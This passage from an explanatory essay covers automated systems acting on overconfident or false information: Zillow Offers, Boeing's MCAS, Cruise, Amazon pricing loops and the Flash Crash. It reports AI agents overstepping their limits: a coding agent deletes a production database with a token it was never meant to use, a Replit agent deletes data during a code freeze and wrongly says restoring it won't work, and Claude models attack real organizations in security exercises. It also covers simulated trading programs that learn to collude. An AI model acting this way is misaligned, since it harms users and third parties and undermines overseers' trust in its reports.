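with both measured as standard deviations. If both are 5%, the fraction is one half, and a house that looks 8% better than its neighbors is probably about 4% better. An overconfident program spoils this correction too. If it thought its errors were only 2.5%, it would believe 80% of the advantage and value the house 6.4% above its neighbors.

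A buyer who makes offers on every house still overpays, because the sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose the buyer offers exactly what the program estimates, with the same 5% errors, and owners who know what their houses are worth accept only offers above that value. Half accept, and the buyer overpays them by 4% on average. If the buyer offers 3% below the estimate, only 27% accept, but the buyer still overpays them by about 3.1% on average.

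### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs the most visited real estate website in the United States and publishes the Zestimate, a computer-generated valuation, for most of the country's homes. In 2018 it started a business called Zillow Offers, which made cash offers for homes, then renovated and resold the ones it bought. The industry calls this model "iBuying". On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the business.

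Zillow originally set its offers using an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets. Investors alleged that this removed the pricing expert from that step, according to *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an order from the federal court in Seattle. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 shows that half of Zestimates were off by more than 2.65% for homes listed for sale, and by more than 7.26% for other homes. Those errors are for a home's current value, but to make money Zillow also had to forecast the price it would get after renovating the home, three to six months later, as Zillow Group (2021) explained on its earnings call.

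In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down its inventory by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to recover (Zillow Group, 2021). The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average price at which Zillow sold homes that year. The average valuation error was probably smaller, because the write-down also allowed for selling costs and because accounting rules require companies to write down homes worth less than they cost without letting them write up the rest.

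Zillow's letter to shareholders is the best evidence of overconfidence. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes Zillow's admission in the letter that its price forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than it had modeled as possible. The range it had modeled was therefore too narrow. WRAL TechWire quotes the letter's target of keeping results within two percentage points either way, but the margin on a home had swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

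The forecast Zillow issued with the closure also seems to have been wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Added to earlier write-downs, that implied a total of at least $544 million for the year, but the actual total was $407.9 million. According to RISMedia (2022), chief executive Rich Barton told investors that by February 2022 homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected.

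Pricing errors account for only part of the losses. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, more than twice the write-downs. It had also lost $320 million in 2020, when it sold about a third as many homes.

### Why Zillow overpaid

The market is the most obvious possible cause of Zillow Offers' closure. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and that in several cities the typical home sold at a loss. This suggests an industry-wide problem, although Zillow made more than a third of iBuyers' purchases that quarter. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, an outside economist blamed the pandemic for breaking the models.

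Fortune (2022) pointed out that 2021 was one of the hottest housing markets the country had ever seen, but Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising. If it expected a home to gain 6% before resale and paid accordingly, a gain of 2% would leave it about 4% short. The slowdown in price growth can explain why the forecasts failed, but not why Zillow had committed so much money based on them.

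Sellers' better knowledge probably contributed to the sudden reversal. Owners know about problems such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbor, and they can compare Zillow's offer with others. But this can't be the main reason, because they knew as much in the spring, when Zillow was making a healthy margin. Their knowledge may have magnified the slowdown's effect on Zillow, since an offer based on older, faster price growth would have looked especially generous once other buyers started bidding less.

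When Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts on October 18, it at first blamed a backlog of renovations and a tight labor market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that overpayment soon emerged as the larger problem. A backlog cannot make a house worth less than its buyer paid, but it delays the resale, which raises holding costs and means the buyer has to predict prices further ahead. If price changes are independent from month to month, holding a home for six months instead of three makes the typical forecasting error about 40% larger.

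Investors who sued Zillow put much of the blame on its managers. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* summarizes their claim that Zillow missed its purchase targets in June 2021 because the algorithms had underestimated how fast prices were rising. The complaint, published by the law firm KTMC (2026), alleges that managers then overrode the pricing model while telling the market they had improved it.

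The court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes an alleged scheme that Zillow called "Project Ketchup" internally because it wanted to catch up with its competitors. Purchasing managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's prices, and the number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in a quarter. Zillow also cut contractors' rates and the amount of work on each house, after which many contractors took fewer jobs or none. If these allegations are true, Zillow partly caused its own renovation backlog.

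No trial has tested these allegations. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needs court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

If the buyer in the earlier example, who makes offers on every house, adds 7% to each estimate, the share of owners who accept rises from 50% to 92%, and the average overpayment nearly doubles, from 4% to 7.8%. Zillow's managers added 7% at most, so the real effect would have been smaller, but such a markup could still account for a good part of an 8% write-down.

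Researchers and investors disagree about where the overconfidence lay. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) describes an overconfident Zillow algorithm that ran without oversight. Investors say that people did intervene and made the offers worse. Both accounts could be true at different times. Most plausibly, a slowdown came just after Zillow had raised its prices and its volume together, much like the bettor who believes 80% and stakes 60%. The published figures don't allow a more exact division of the blame.

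### Why the damage stayed mostly with Zillow

Zillow's shareholders bore most of the loss, and about a quarter of its staff lost their jobs. Zillow was too small a buyer to affect the housing market much. iBuyers together accounted for a record 1.9% of the market in the third quarter of 2021, and Zillow alone for roughly 0.7%, judging by its share of their purchases. *The Market Impact of the Closure of Zillow Offers* (Calculated Risk, 2021), published the day after the announcement, pointed to very low inventories, low mortgage rates and favorable demographics, all of which made Zillow's homes easier to sell.

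The housing market also moves slowly. Knight lost its money in about 45 minutes, whereas Zillow had weeks to notice the problem and stop signing contracts. Even after it stopped, Zillow remained exposed because it still had to buy the homes already under contract.

A similar error could become systemic if one company owned a large share of the homes for sale in a city. Its discounted resales would lower the valuations of neighboring homes, including those that other companies held. The same could happen if many smaller buyers relied on similar forecasts and tried to sell at once. Debt would make either case worse. Zillow had borrowed to buy homes, but it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its main internet business earned $545 million before tax that year. A company without such resources might have had to sell thousands of homes quickly to repay its lenders, who would have shared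 the loss if the sales raised too little.

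## Control systems that act on false information about their surroundings

Zillow had weeks to notice that its estimates were wrong. The software in an aircraft or a driverless car acts on each new measurement almost immediately, so there may be only seconds to catch an error. A false measurement can cause serious harm even when the rule for responding to it is sound.

### The control cycle

A control system repeatedly takes measurements, uses them to estimate the state of its surroundings, and acts. A thermostat that starts the boiler below 18 degrees works this way. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the boiler runs for longer. The thermostat needs no information about the window, because the window's effect shows up in the next reading.

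Measuring again doesn't help a control system when every reading has the same error, even if its rule and equipment are sound. A thermostat set to 18 degrees that reads 10 degrees low because it hangs in a draft will keep the boiler on until the room reaches 28 degrees. If the boiler is too weak to get the room that warm, it will run all winter.

A simple controller with no estimate of how likely its sensor is to be wrong acts on a false reading exactly as it would on a true one. In effect, it treats the sensor as close to 100% reliable.

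### What extra sensors add

A controller with a single sensor can't distinguish a fault from a real change unless some other measurement contradicts the reading. With two sensors, it can detect a fault when they disagree, but it can't tell which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading and so ignore one faulty sensor.

Suppose each sensor gives a badly false reading on one flight in a thousand, independently of the others.

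| Sensors | Rule | Acts on a false reading | Switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust the sensor | 1 flight in 1,000 | Never |
| 2 | Act only if they agree | At most 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| 3 | Use the middle reading | At most about 3 in 1,000,000 | Never |

Two sensors are enough for a function the machine can do without, because the system can switch the function off when they disagree. A function that has to keep working needs three, since with only two, a fault in either would switch it off, and this would happen twice as often as a single sensor fails.

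These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If one in twenty false readings has a cause that affects every sensor in the same way, such as ice, the controller will act on false readings on about one flight in 20,000, whether it has two sensors or three. That is only 20 times better than a single sensor, while the table shows an improvement of more than 300 times.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

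An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

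Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's official investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had just fitted as a replacement. The automated flight-control system, MCAS, was using this sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right one (at one point, 18 degrees compared with −3).

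According to the report's timeline, MCAS pushed the nose down 26 times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain kept bringing it back up with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. Using the switches reset MCAS, so it could act again five seconds later. These corrections could not fix the faulty sensor's error, so MCAS soon pushed the nose down again.

The captain countered 21 of these commands, then handed control to the first officer without saying how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the stabilizer setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than 50 seconds. The captain had kept control by holding it above about 5. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, over the regulatory limit of 75, but the aircraft kept descending.

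The right sensor's low angle reading, the roughly level nose and the relatively high airspeed were all evidence that the aircraft was not about to stall, but MCAS used none of it. The pilots should at least have received a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but an ordinary programming error had disabled that warning on aircraft without an optional display. Overconfidence in the sensor doesn't explain that error.

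### Boeing's assumptions about the pilots

MCAS never estimated the probability that its sensor was right. The clearest overconfidence was in the safety assessment.

Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within three seconds. It also assumed that they would then trim away the force on the column. It therefore classed the failure as "Major" in normal flight, a category that allows up to one failure per 100,000 flight hours. The next most severe category, "Hazardous", allows one per 10 million and would have required a more rigorous analysis of how the failure could arise.

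The tests behind this rating left out much of what happened on flight 610. Boeing simulated an unwanted stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees, but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which also sets off alarms. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each command fully.

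On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, much as Boeing had assumed, but did not use the trim switches until the activation had lasted 10 seconds. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had experienced the same fault and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log left out the most important details, so the next crew had little warning.

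The sensors rarely failed. Boeing counted 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around takeoff, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, roughly the maximum rate allowed for a "Hazardous" failure. KNKT estimated one failure per million hours for the MAX, but based this on a single event. Even at the lower rate, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year would have about one failure a year. The more serious mistake was to assume that pilots would reliably handle a failure.

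The report lists nine contributing factors and does not rank them. They include the single sensor and the assumptions about pilots, but also the faulty repair, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. Overconfidence in the design therefore explains only part of the accident.

### From one aircraft to the fleet

About 250 MAX aircraft were in service when flight 610 crashed, and all of them had the same weakness. Boeing issued a bulletin to pilots and began work on new software. On March 10, 2019, before that software was ready, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) describes another false angle-of-attack reading shortly after takeoff.

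Ethiopia's final report blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, set off by one faulty sensor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). US and French investigators criticized the report. In its comments, the US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. If a bird did break the vane, the sensor failures in the two accidents were unrelated, but MCAS responded to the false reading in the same way both times.

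The NTSB had already examined both crashes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. It did not judge the pilots' actions, but it was concerned that neither crew had responded as the safety assessment assumed, and it pointed to the many alarms they faced at once.

Every MAX was at risk because they all had the same design. Faults did not spread from one aircraft to another, so grounding the fleet stopped further accidents of this kind.

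The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The readings on flight 610 differed by almost four times that amount. Aviation Today (2020) reported that a disagreement lasting a specified time disables the wider system that contains MCAS. Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can keep flying without MCAS.

Comparing sensors can still miss errors with a shared cause. Each angle-of-attack sensor contains two resolvers, which measure the position of its vane, and KNKT found that one wrongly set switch on the repair shop's equipment could bias both. If the shop had miscalibrated the sensors on both sides of an aircraft by the same amount, the new check would have found no disagreement. Boeing therefore also added limits that work even when the sensors are wrong. MCAS can give only one command for each high reading, and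 it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract.

### Cruise in San Francisco

A driverless car also needs a plan for what to do after a crash. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, programmed its cars either to stay where they were or to pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the choice depended on the other road users involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

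On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, then classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the other driver hit her. The car's mistake came later, when it misjudged the collision and what to do next. This agrees with Cruise's own recall report, but Cruise also paid for Exponent's investigation.

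Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but only if nobody is under the car. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as the risk and delay that pulling over would avoid. The car should then move only if its confidence that it won't drag anyone is at least 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. A classifier's 99% confidence in a side impact would fall well short of that. The recall report mentions no confidence score, so it is unclear whether the car computed one that was too high or computed none, but either way the decision to move implied far too much confidence.

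The physical harm was local, but all 950 cars running the software had the defect. The circumstances that triggered it were so rare that Cruise needed about three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data to find out when the failure could recur. Ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Cruise then changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay put.

The software defect can explain the need for a recall, but the wider damage to Cruise's business came partly through its dealings with regulators. According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits on October 24, stating among other reasons that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later.

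### An AI agent in the wrong environment

Software engineers usually test changes in "staging", a copy of their system that customers don't use, before applying them to "production", the live version. An AI agent that mistakes production for staging can cause damage with an action that would have been harmless in staging.

A coding agent seems to have acted on false information about its surroundings in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in staging. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the company's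 cloud provider. The command deleted the production database in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This explanation fits what the agent did, but it is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behavior whatever the real cause. The guess was easy to check. Unlike MCAS, which could use only the sensor its designers had connected to it, an agent can often look for more information before it acts.

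The token gave the agent far more power than it needed. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane complains that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab disputes this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. Both agree that the command took effect immediately. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

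The harm spread because many businesses depended on one database. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The failure was systemic for PocketOS, but there is no sign that it damaged other Railway customers' data. Railway later recovered everything from a separate backup. It now delays all such deletions by 48 hours, so a wrong guess no longer causes immediate data loss.

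A similar failure had occurred in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted production data during a "code freeze", a period when nobody was supposed to make changes. The agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Lemkin restored it anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. That separation should make an agent's mistakes about its surroundings less likely to affect live data.

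### When the evidence was there

Better information may not be enough if an agent explains it away. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first thought the main cause was the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise.

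After a closer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet but kept stating it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize a real system. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

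Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearly stating which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented this attack, but would be less reliable with a model that explains away contrary evidence.

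In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so they might act differently on a real network.

The direct harm was limited to a small number of outside organizations, but it sometimes spread beyond a single target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

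## Feedback between automated decisions and the data they use

On flight 610, the sensor's error stayed about the same size whatever MCAS did. In other systems, acting on an error makes it larger. A program that buys shares pushes their price up, and if it also treats a rising price as a reason to buy, one mistaken purchase leads to another. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's actions change the data on which its next actions depend. Whether an error in such a loop fades or grows depends mainly on how much each round multiplies it.

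### Loop gain and delay

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound goes around repeatedly. It fades if each pass returns it at 80% of its previous strength, and builds into a howl if each pass returns it at 120%. The loop gain, *g*, is the factor by which each round multiplies a deviation, so after *n* rounds the deviation is *g*^*n* times its original size. Over ten rounds, a deviation of 10 shrinks to about 1 at a gain of 0.8 and grows to about 62 at a gain of 1.2.

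The gain *g* is negative when a system overcorrects, as when a room that was too cold becomes too hot. The swings shrink if *g* is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1. In general, a deviation dies out only if *g* is between −1 and 1.

A positive gain *g* below 1 can still do harm if a new error enters on every round. If each new error has size *e*, the total builds up toward *e*/(1 − *g*), which is ten times *e* when *g* is 0.9.

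Overconfidence can raise the gain, because a system that treats its data as more reliable than it is reacts to it more strongly. The house valuation program in the earlier example should have treated half of any apparent advantage as real, but it treated 80% as real because it underestimated its own errors. Suppose the program's owner buys so many houses in a small town that every extra 1% the owner pays raises the program's next estimates by 1.5%. At the correct 50%, the gain is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so an error in the estimates shrinks over time. At 80%, the gain is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the error grows.

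Delay can make a sensible correction unstable. A warehouse program might count the stock each morning, order whatever is missing and send back any surplus. If deliveries arrive before the next count, a shortage of 100 units disappears in one round. If they take a day longer, the count is still 100 units short on the second morning, and the program orders them again. The warehouse is 100 over by the fourth morning and 100 short again by the seventh, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With two days of extra delay the swings grow, first to 200 units over and then to 400 short.

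The warehouse's counts are accurate every morning, but its program treats an old shortage as a new one and reorders goods that are already on their way. Subtracting those goods from each order, or ordering only half of what is missing, would stabilize the stock in both cases.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

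Two sellers each listed a new copy, and each seller's program set its price based on the other's. One seller, profnath, charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, just low enough to be the cheapest. The other, bordeebook, charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook didn't own a copy and charged more to cover buying one elsewhere if someone ordered it.

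The loop gain is the product of the two multipliers, about 1.268, so the price rose by almost 27% a round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million in 39 rounds, or less than six weeks at the programs' pace of one round a day. Applying bordeebook's markup to the $1.73 million price that Eisen's laboratory first saw, then running ten more rounds, gives $23.7 million, which matches the book's peak price on April 18.

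Someone at profnath then cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically set its own to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. With the same multipliers still in use, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days.

Either rule would have been harmless against a human competitor with some idea of what the book was worth. Together, they left each program with only the rival's price as evidence, and that price was mostly derived from its own earlier price. Eisen blamed the lack of a "sanity check", and a maximum price would have stopped the climb. Outside evidence would also have helped. If bordeebook's program had averaged its usual marked-up price with a fixed reference price of $100, the gain would have fallen to 0.63 and both sellers' prices would have settled at around $137.

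The sellers stated no probabilities. Their prices imply absurd confidence that somebody would pay them, but an unsold listing costs very little, so the sellers had little reason to check. The harm was limited to two overpriced listings because buyers could see the price and walk away. In a financial market, the buyers may also be automated and may not reject a bad price.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

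On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% on worries about European government debt when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* remains the official account.

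At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index, to protect shares it already owned against a fall. Each contract covered about $55,000 of shares, for a total of $4.1 billion. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes, the company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished within 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

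High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and they began selling to reduce their holdings. The price fell 3% in the next four minutes. As buyers became scarce, these firms increasingly traded with each other. In 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. Buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

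At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically after the sharp price moves, and some firms stopped trading altogether. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces findings that one firm's withdrawal may matter little, but a crisis can develop when many withdraw together. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers had posted at absurd prices because exchange rules required them to quote something. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

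This was a brief systemic failure of the market itself, unlike the Knight failure two years later. Most prices had returned to sensible levels by 3:00 p.m.

### Why volume was a misleading signal

Selling in proportion to volume is a common and usually sensible rule. Heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers, so a large order should move the price less. On May 6, however, much of the volume came from fast traders quickly passing the same contracts among themselves, and some of it originated with the selling program itself.

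In a simple model of this loop, each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. This adds *m* trades to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09*m* contracts in the next minute. The loop gain is therefore 0.09*m*. If *m* is 2, the gain is 0.18 and the feedback raises the program's sales by 22%. If *m* is 5, it raises them by 82%. If *m* is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts.

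The model is not an estimate of what happened, because volume in the real market also rose for reasons unrelated to the program. But it shows that the 9% limit was weaker than it looked. The limit capped the program's share of trading but not its speed, so it would have let the program sell fastest when contracts were changing hands most often and buyers who would hold them were hardest to find.

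Price was a better signal, and it was available throughout. A program that slowed its selling as the price fell would have benefited from a negative feedback loop. The fund company's program did not estimate how many buyers were left, so it was never overconfident in the stated sense. But selling at any price implies near certainty that the market could absorb the sale, and the people who chose the settings made that judgment, perhaps without considering it.

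### The dispute over the cause

The selling program was only one of the causes in the official findings. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* outlines the findings, which have separate parts on the selling pressure, the withdrawal of other traders and other possible factors. Most news coverage still focused on the single large seller, and CME Group, which operates the exchange, objected almost at once.

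CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and that the company had sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The first point is weak because daily volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. A better comparison is with selling by traders who meant to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes. By the staffs' figures, these traders sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and the program accounted for about 35,000, or 44%.

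CME's second point is much stronger. The program kept selling by the same rule until about 2:51, well after the pause, and the price rose anyway. So the program's selling alone was not enough to push the market down. It seems to have done so only because buyers were already withdrawing, and the pause gave some of them time to return.

In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders. Using records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, they found that these firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The firms had never been willing to hold more than a few thousand contracts between them, and this was still true on May 6, so it is hard to say that their programs malfunctioned. On ordinary days their trading had supplied buyers for small orders, but when a very large order arrived,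 they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which added to the volume that the selling program was measuring.

In 2015 US authorities offered a third explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders think that prices were about to move. They said that on May 6, 2010, his program maintained sell orders that at times made up 20% to 29% of all those visible in the E-mini market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and a judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

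Sarao's conviction for manipulation doesn't establish that he caused the crash. The authorities said only that he had contributed to it by making the market look more lopsided than it was. He switched off his program at about 2:40, after it had run for more than two hours and just before the steepest part of the fall. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it. They blamed the existing market conditions together with the large sale and how the company carried it out.

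Feedback between the selling program and the fast traders seems the most likely cause of the crash. Sarao may have made an unsettled market slightly worse, but the feedback fits the timing far better.

### Speculators that learn to use the loop

On May 6 the feedback hurt the fund company, which sold many of its contracts at prices its own program had helped to push down. Other traders can profit from a feedback loop if they understand it. Economists have long studied speculators who trade ahead of positive-feedback investors, meaning people or programs that buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

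Suppose a share costs $100, every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1, and positive-feedback investors ("followers") trade 600 shares in the direction of every $1 move. The loop gain is 0.6, meaning that each price move causes another 0.6 times as large. A speculator buys 1,000 shares at an average of $100.50, which raises the price to $101. The followers buy 600 shares, then 360, then 216, and so on, and the price approaches $102.50. The speculator then sells at an average of $102, making $1,500. The sale lowers the price, which causes the followers to sell through the same loop, and the price returns to about $100.

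The followers lose $1,500 in this example, buying at an average of $101.75 and selling at $100.75. Without them, the speculator would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing.

Speculators don't always destabilize prices this way. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) generalizes the best-known model of this kind, from 1990, and includes an example in which speculation stabilizes prices. The outcome depends partly on what speculators know and when they learn it.

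Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have applied the idea to AI. The abstract in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes three groups: positive-feedback investors, a few well-informed speculators, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices with limited money. If the arbitrageurs had unlimited money, they would sell into any bubble and stop it from growing.

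The speculators are programs that learn from simulated trading. They take into account how an action now will change the situations they face later, so they can learn that buying at a high price is worthwhile if followers will then push it higher. In slides for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) shows that these programs learn to build a bubble by buying aggressively in tandem and then unwind their positions together, which produces a crash-like reversal. Prices become more volatile and the market more fragile.

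The coordination matters because each speculator has an incentive to sell just before the others. If one sells early, the bubble may burst before its rivals can sell, which would give them less reason to help build the next one. In the model, the programs learn not to sell early.

In an earlier model by the same three economists, very noisy prices can lead programs to collude in a less sophisticated way, through a learning error that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". A program tries aggressive trading, loses money through bad luck, and gives up the strategy without testing it enough. If all the programs do this, they all trade cautiously, compete less and earn more. This is a kind of overconfidence, because each program treats a few unlucky results as conclusive. Here it raises the programs' profits but harms everyone else by making the market less liquid and prices less informative.

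All of these results come from simulations. They show that learning programs can find such strategies when the market has the right features, but not that any program has done so with real money.

### Amplification by mistake and amplification for profit

A price chart may look much the same whether a program amplified a price movement by accident or because it was profitable. The two cases need different remedies, since better calibration helps only when the amplification was accidental.

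The booksellers and the fund company had nothing to gain from the feedback and would have welcomed a correction. Their programs misread data that the programs' own actions had distorted. Using outside evidence, limiting prices or responding more slowly would each have weakened the feedback, with little disadvantage to the owners.

The speculators in Dou and Goldstein's model profit from the feedback. They are right about what the followers will do, and if they predicted it more accurately, they could exploit it better. Improving their calibration could therefore make the market less stable. The followers are the overconfident ones, because they treat a price rise that the speculators created as evidence of value. They could protect themselves by reacting less to recent prices. In the example above, halving their response would cut the feedback gain to 0.3 and the speculator's profit from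 $1,500 to about $430.

Otherwise the remedy has to change which strategies are profitable, through rules against manipulation or limits on positions. Spoofing laws depend on the trader's intent. Prosecutors could establish Sarao's intent partly because he had asked a programmer for the tools he used. But a learning program may arrive at a manipulative strategy that no one at the firm asked for or knows about.

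Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about both kinds of amplification. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) considered how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. A Global Trading piece with the same title reported his concern that "deep trading agents" might worsen a shock or collude in ways that are hard to detect. It also reported the warning that heads of trading would be responsible for whatever their systems did.

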